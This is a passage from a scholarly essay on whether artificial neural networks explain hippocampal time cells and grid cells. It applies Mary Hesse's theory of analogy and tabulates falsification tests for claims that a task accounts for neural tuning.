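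The theorems concern two solutions to the same task, so even complete convergence would not show that a model and a brain with similar solutions share a task. A different objective might have the same solution, which Schaeffer and colleagues describe as a many-to-one relation between objectives and solutions. To support the inference from similar solutions to a shared task, researchers have to show that plausible rival objectives produce different solutions.

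A model also gains support when it correctly predicts something not yet measured. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, circuit models of grid cells predicted that pairs of cells would keep the same relationship across environments and behavioral states, and experiments later confirmed this. Dorrell and Whittington report that a theory of efficient path integration predicted small angles between the lattices of successive modules, which match the measured angles. They also value trained networks for trying out hypotheses quickly, provided that researchers then simplify the networks enough to analyze them.

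### Known, different and undecided

In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse described how models lead to such predictions. She sorted a model's properties into three groups. The positive analogy contains those the model is known to share with its target, the negative analogy those known to differ, and the neutral analogy those not yet compared. Billiard balls, for instance, move and collide as gas molecules do, but unlike the molecules they have a color. Predictions come from the neutral analogy, which suggests what to look for in the target.

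For time cells and networks, the positive analogy includes reliable peaks and sequences that depend on the stimulus when the task requires memory. The negative analogy includes the lack of spikes and noise in most networks, and the difference in experience between a network that has learned one task and an animal that has learned many. The neutral analogy includes the open questions of whether the same units keep their peak times when the delay changes and whether the tuning helps either system learn.

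Hesse also required a causal connection within the model. It is reasonable to infer that the target has some further property only if the shared properties help to produce that property in the model and the known differences don't affect the connection. This condition is a problem for the functional argument, because Lin and colleagues found that removing time-cell-like units did no more damage than removing random ones. The test could have missed a moderate difference, but it provides no evidence that the peaks themselves support performance. Without such a connection in the network, there is no basis for inferring one in the hippocampus.

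### Tests that a strong claim would have to survive

A claim that a task explains time cells implies predictions about both networks and animals. The table lists tests of each kind and results that would count against the claim.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The task produces the tuning | train many networks on the task and on control tasks, and count the successful ones that develop it | most successful networks lack the tuning, or control networks have it as often |
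| The tuning does not come from incidental choices | vary the starting weights, output format, dropout and learning rate | the tuning disappears while accuracy stays the same |
| The match goes beyond the properties used to select the units | predict each unit's peak time after a change of delay, and compare the pattern with neurons | two animals resemble each other much more than the network resembles either |
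| The same demand shapes the brain | remove the demand in animals and networks alike | the neurons keep their tuning and the units lose it |
| The units and neurons have the same function | shift their timing during a delay in both systems | behavior changes in one and not in the other, or changes in opposite directions |
| The mechanism is the same | identify the units that drive the sequence and look for their counterparts in recordings | the sequence in the brain has a different source |

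The comparison with a second animal matters because, except by chance, no network can match a population of neurons better than another brain of the same species does. Researchers should also choose the statistic and control tasks before they see the results, since the grid cell studies show how easily a search through settings can produce the desired pattern.

The strictest of these tests is to remove a demand from both systems. Testing the value explanation this way means using a delay that is equally likely to end at every moment. Ramps that come from estimating value should then disappear, both in trained networks and in animals that have learned the new schedule. Some ramps would probably remain, because Huang, Shamsnia and colleagues recorded visual and parietal neurons that ramped in mice with no task at all. The value explanation would then hold at most for the neurons whose ramps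 disappeared.
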